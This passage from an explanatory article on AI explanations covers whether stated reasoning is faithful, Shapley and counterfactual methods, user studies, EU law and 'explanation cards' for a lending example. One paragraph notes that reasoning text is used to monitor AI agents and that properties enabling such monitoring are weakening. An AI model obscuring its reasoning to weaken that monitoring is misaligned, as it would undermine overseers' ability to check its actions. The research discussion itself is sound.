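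The opposite error comes from inputs unlike the model's training data. Reasoning that stops halfway is unusual text, and that alone may change the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that simply counting changed answers greatly overstated how much a model depended on its reasoning, because disrupting the format was enough to alter its behaviour. A comparison of partial reasoning with neutral filler showed that the content still had a modest but statistically reliable effect.

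*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter criterion. It edits a reasoning step so that a known new answer should follow, and counts a change in the model's answer only if it matches that new answer. If a step in a sum changes from 12 to 13, a final answer of 17 should become 18. A change to 40 would show only that the edit had disturbed the model.

Even faithful reasoning may be a poor summary. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' written reasoning was more than five times as long as the explanations given to users, but less useful for predicting the models' other answers. Developers also use reasoning text to monitor AI agents, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

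### What carries over from tables

A word's attribution score still doesn't predict the effect of replacing that word. Günther and colleagues proved their theorems only for tabular data, but a simple argument gives a similar result for DeltaTrace. Suppose the token "6" appears in neither the woman's application nor the response, and an engineer alters the numbers that represent that token when the model reads it. DeltaTrace's two runs and its scores stay the same, but the model may now treat an application with £6,000 of debt completely differently.

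Features that always occur together also remain a problem. Suppose a language model follows model A's policy of lending to anyone with a permanent job. In one explanation its decisions are attributed to the job, and in another to the account. If Mayne and colleagues' test drew its questions from the bank's records, both explanations would predict every answer correctly. A written explanation can include a rule for kinds of applicants missing from the records, but checking that rule requires running the model on such an applicant.

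The guarantees are harder to transfer. Qwen3-8B has several hundred times as many parameters as the largest networks De Palma and colleagues tested. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how close an edited text is to the original, but they do not claim to find the smallest edit that works. The results for shallow trees and limited curvature require a known limit on the model, and neither DeltaTrace nor Ellmer supplies one.

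The bank can still query a language model directly by replacing £9,000 with £6,000 in the application and running the model again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, so the bank should run both versions several times before it tells the woman that paying off £3,000 would make a difference.

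## What people can do with an explanation, and how to check it

Fraud analysts might use an explanation to decide whether to block a payment, and radiologists might use one to decide whether to trust a computer's reading of an X-ray. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people the same predictions with and without explanations and comparing their decisions.

### Explanations and human decisions

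*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they filled in absent features. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about whether a case was risky. They always saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high".

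No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident. Compared with no explanation, conditional filling-in gave 1.58 times the odds of reporting higher confidence and 0.99 times the odds of a correct decision. The margin of error for accuracy is roughly 0.7 to 1.4, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, where people rely too much on a machine. Higher confidence is a reason to suspect this, but counting how often people accepted wrong predictions would give better evidence.

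Participants found the explanations clearest when the program sampled a value for each absent feature independently. This method ignores all correlations between the absent features, so it creates especially unrealistic inputs. Standard measures of explanation quality, such as deletion tests, did not identify the explanations that people found clear.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations written by language models with other kinds of help. In one experiment, 100 students each solved ten visual puzzles. In another, 80 students each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone with AI help saw a model's answers, four of which were wrong. The table shows some of the results.

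| Task | Shown with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT | Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

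On the puzzles, people who read a fluent explanation corrected fewer than half as many errors as people who saw probabilities. This could be chance, because the differences between the four groups with AI help were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw answers from different models, with explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and probabilities from a specialised puzzle network, so one model's errors may have been easier to spot.

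People did best on the LSAT questions when they read written explanations, getting 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the model's answer and 60% for the model alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument may suit a verbal question better than a visual one. The probabilities were also less useful here because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers. Even with explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

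In two smaller experiments, explanations also raised confidence more than accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer puzzles in stages. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When an explanation was added, accuracy was 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

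Explanations helped professionals in both experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards with the help of a model's quality score. Some also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. The workers with heatmaps had a balanced accuracy (which gives sound and defective boards equal weight) of 96.3%, compared with 88.6% for the others. The heatmap group also corrected more of the model's errors (96.9% versus 86.4%).

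In the second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, mainly because they accepted more of the model's correct predictions. But they also overruled fewer of its wrong predictions, 50.8% compared with 57.7% without heatmaps.

One possible reason for the mixed results is that some explanations are easier to check than others. A factory worker can look at the highlighted part of the board, and a student can follow an argument about a logic question, but an analyst has no similar way to check a Shapley value of −0.15. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants overwhelmingly rated the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether or not they also saw an explanation. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so they don't show that ease of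 checking is the cause.

### What European law requires

The Austrian phone customer's right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The explanation has to be short and clear, which makes it hard for the recipient to verify. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, records that an expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the formula, the customer's value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The customer could then have checked whether the formula produced those scores.

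A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method a trade secret. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court could therefore examine details that the customer never receives.

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for "high-risk" systems. As Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, discuss two of the Act's provisions:

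- Article 13 requires the system's provider to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The instructions must describe the system's limitations and, where applicable, how to interpret its results.
- Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions that harm them, and of the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give them this right.

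Parliament and the member states postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Companies can already use SHAP or counterfactuals to prepare, but using either does not by itself show that an explanation meets the legal standard.

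### When the bank chooses the explanation

A bank that must justify a refusal has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this situation, where interests conflict, from a cooperative one, such as engineers debugging their own model. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and even the model, and each choice can change the explanation.

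Suppose a bank's model subtracts 0.10 from every woman's score, and half of its past applicants are women. If the bank compares a woman with all past applicants, sex gets a Shapley value of −0.05. If it compares her only with other women, the value is zero. Both calculations are correct, but the second doesn't show the discrimination. An examiner can reveal it by changing the sex on her application to male and running the model again, which raises her score by 0.10.

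Bordt and colleagues show that a provider can have many ways to explain the same decision. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. A provider can also alter the model's outputs for unrealistic inputs, which changes some explanations without affecting any real decision.

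*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Danry and colleagues that misleading explanations can be more persuasive than accurate ones.

An examiner needs to be able to query a model to check whether an explanation matches it. Bordt and colleagues argue that the explanation is then redundant, because the examiner can test the model's decisions directly. This argument is convincing when the examiner has a specific suspicion, such as sex discrimination, but less so when nobody knows what to look for. Even then, the examiner could run an explanation method they chose themselves. Bordt and colleagues also leave open which legal questions an examiner could settle through queries alone.

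An explanation the bank chose can still help the applicant if it is a binding promise. If the bank commits to lending once she has paid off £3,000 of debt, she can hold it to that, whatever its reasons for suggesting that she reduce her debt rather than raise her income.

### Checking an explanation step by step

Suppose a bank employee sees the woman's score of 0.35 and her Shapley value of −0.15 for debt, and wants to advise her.

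The employee should begin by stating the question precisely. "Why did the bank refuse her?" could be about what sets her apart from the average applicant, which a Shapley value describes, or about what would change the decision. "Would the bank lend to her if she owed £6,000 and nothing else changed?" is more precise because it specifies the change and has a yes or no answer.

The next step is to run the model on the inputs that matter, which earlier results showed can be more reliable than reading attributions. In the linear lending model, a debt of £6,000 gives a score of 0.50, so the bank would approve her. The employee should also try changes that could easily happen while she repays. If her income falls by £1,000, her score is 0.49 and the bank refuses her, so the plan has no margin for error.

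When there are too many possibilities to try, or nobody knows which feature to investigate, people can use an explanation to decide where to look. Whoever produces the explanation should report the baseline and the rule for filling in absent features. An adequate description would be "compared with 1,000 past applicants, with absent values drawn without regard to the known ones". Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that tables of data rarely have a neutral baseline. For a counterfactual, the report should state how the program measured distance and which features it could change, and for an anchor, how the program drew its samples.

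The analyst should then measure how far the queries lie from the data. A simple way is to scale the features, calculate each query's distance from its nearest past record, and compare these distances with those of real applicants whom the bank left out of the records. If most queries are farther away than almost all the real applicants, the explanation relies heavily on inputs unlike the data. With many features, distances become less informative, and a classifier trained to tell real records from artificial ones may work better.

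In the lending example with two yes/no features, four of the nine queries listed for model C's Shapley calculation used combinations of features that no past applicant had. The analyst can also work out how much the answers to these queries could change the score. The job's score was (3 + a − 3b)/8, where a is the output for applicants with only a job and b is the output for applicants with only an account. If a and b can each range from 0 to 1, the score can range from 0 to 1/2. The model's actual outputs determine a single score within that range, but the analyst has no past cases for checking whether those outputs are sensible.

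Checking stability takes several tests. The analyst can repeat the calculation with new random samples, another reasonable baseline and slightly different applicants. If the bank may replace its model, the analyst should also test the advice on a newly trained one. Bordt and colleagues found that, for a typical applicant in the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression. If small, arbitrary choices reverse the advice, the employee should not pass it on.

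Finally, the explanation should specify the cases it covers. "Paying off debt helps" could be a claim about this applicant, people like her or everyone. The employee needs to know which incomes, debts and lengths of employment the claim covers, and whether a proof or only a sample of queries supports it.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose putting this information on an "explanation card". Their example for a loan uses a decision tree trained on German data. It advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks (DM), and adds three kinds of information:

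- The advice still works if the applicant saves more than 100 DM, but not if they open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference.
- Changes in other features, such as their job or the number of people they support financially, may alter the decision.
- The same refusal and advice apply to similar applicants who are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have less than 100 DM in savings.

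The guarantees behind such a card cover boxes, which give a lower and an upper limit for each feature. Let t be the score needed for approval, x₀ the applicant and x_C the counterfactual. The counterfactual is stable if

f(x) ≥ t for every x in some box around x_C

The advice is stable around the applicant if

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀) for every x in some box around x₀

In the second case, the bank now refuses everyone in the box but would accept them all after the same change. Günther and colleagues prove that either guarantee makes a counterfactual informative.

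Suppose the bank advises the woman who earns £28,000 to cut her debt to £5,000. Under the linear model, the bank could give her a card promising the loan if she earns more than £26,000 and owes less than £5,200, however long she has been in her job. Anyone who meets both conditions scores above 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.26 = 0.50. She could therefore change jobs while paying down her debt, which the nearest counterfactual did not allow.

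The card for SHAP has to be more technical. In one of Günther and colleagues' heart-disease examples, a plot of SHAP values suggests that a patient's predicted risk would rise with age, but the model's prediction for that patient falls. This can happen because a change in age also alters the SHAP values of other features. The program therefore varies only age for each of the 50 patients most similar to this one, and the card shows the largest and smallest changes in the prediction as two dotted lines. The reader can use the plot to estimate the effect of age for similar patients only if the lines are close together. If the program tries only recorded patients, the changes for other patients in the same region may fall outside the lines.

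A separate result gives a condition under which the plots together describe the model well. Suppose that, within a region, fixing any one of the d features leaves that feature's SHAP value with an average variance of at most ε. Then a sum of one-feature curves matches the model there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With three features and an ε of 0.0001, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.03.

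The bank still produces the card, so the conflict of interest remains. But a false guarantee is easier to expose than a selective attribution, because one refused application inside the promised box disproves it. The box may be too small to be useful, or too difficult to prove for a large network, but the card would at least show this limitation. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards prevent misunderstandings, which matters because explanations easily raise people's confidence.

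They argue that cards could help companies meet Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act, although the Act's technical standards are still being developed. Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the paper's authors, is due to speak on the subject in Paris on 9 December 2026, according to the programme for NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference. In her abstract, she questions the legal use of post-hoc explanations for complex models and proposes adding "concrete, valid interpretations", which the cards are meant to provide.

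### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The bank could publish the linear lending model's four numbers. The woman could then work out the effect of any repayment herself, without a baseline or artificial applicants.

The main objection to a simple model is that it may be less accurate. Bordt and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that the loss of accuracy can be small. Linear regression and the random forest did about equally well on test cases from the diabetes data, and the two types of model had similarly low error rates on a breast-cancer dataset. These are small medical tables, so the results are weak evidence for a bank with millions of records and no evidence for photographs or text. A bank can measure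 the loss on its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing them on later applicants. It should weigh any loss against the harm from mistakes that a readable model would make easier to find.

Even a simple type of model can be hard to read if, for example, it is a sum with 200 terms. A bank can also choose among several simple models that perform equally well. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate than post-hoc explanations, but they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict.

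A manager can tell from the formula for model A, B or C whether the bank will lend to someone with a permanent job and no account, but not whether that person will repay.
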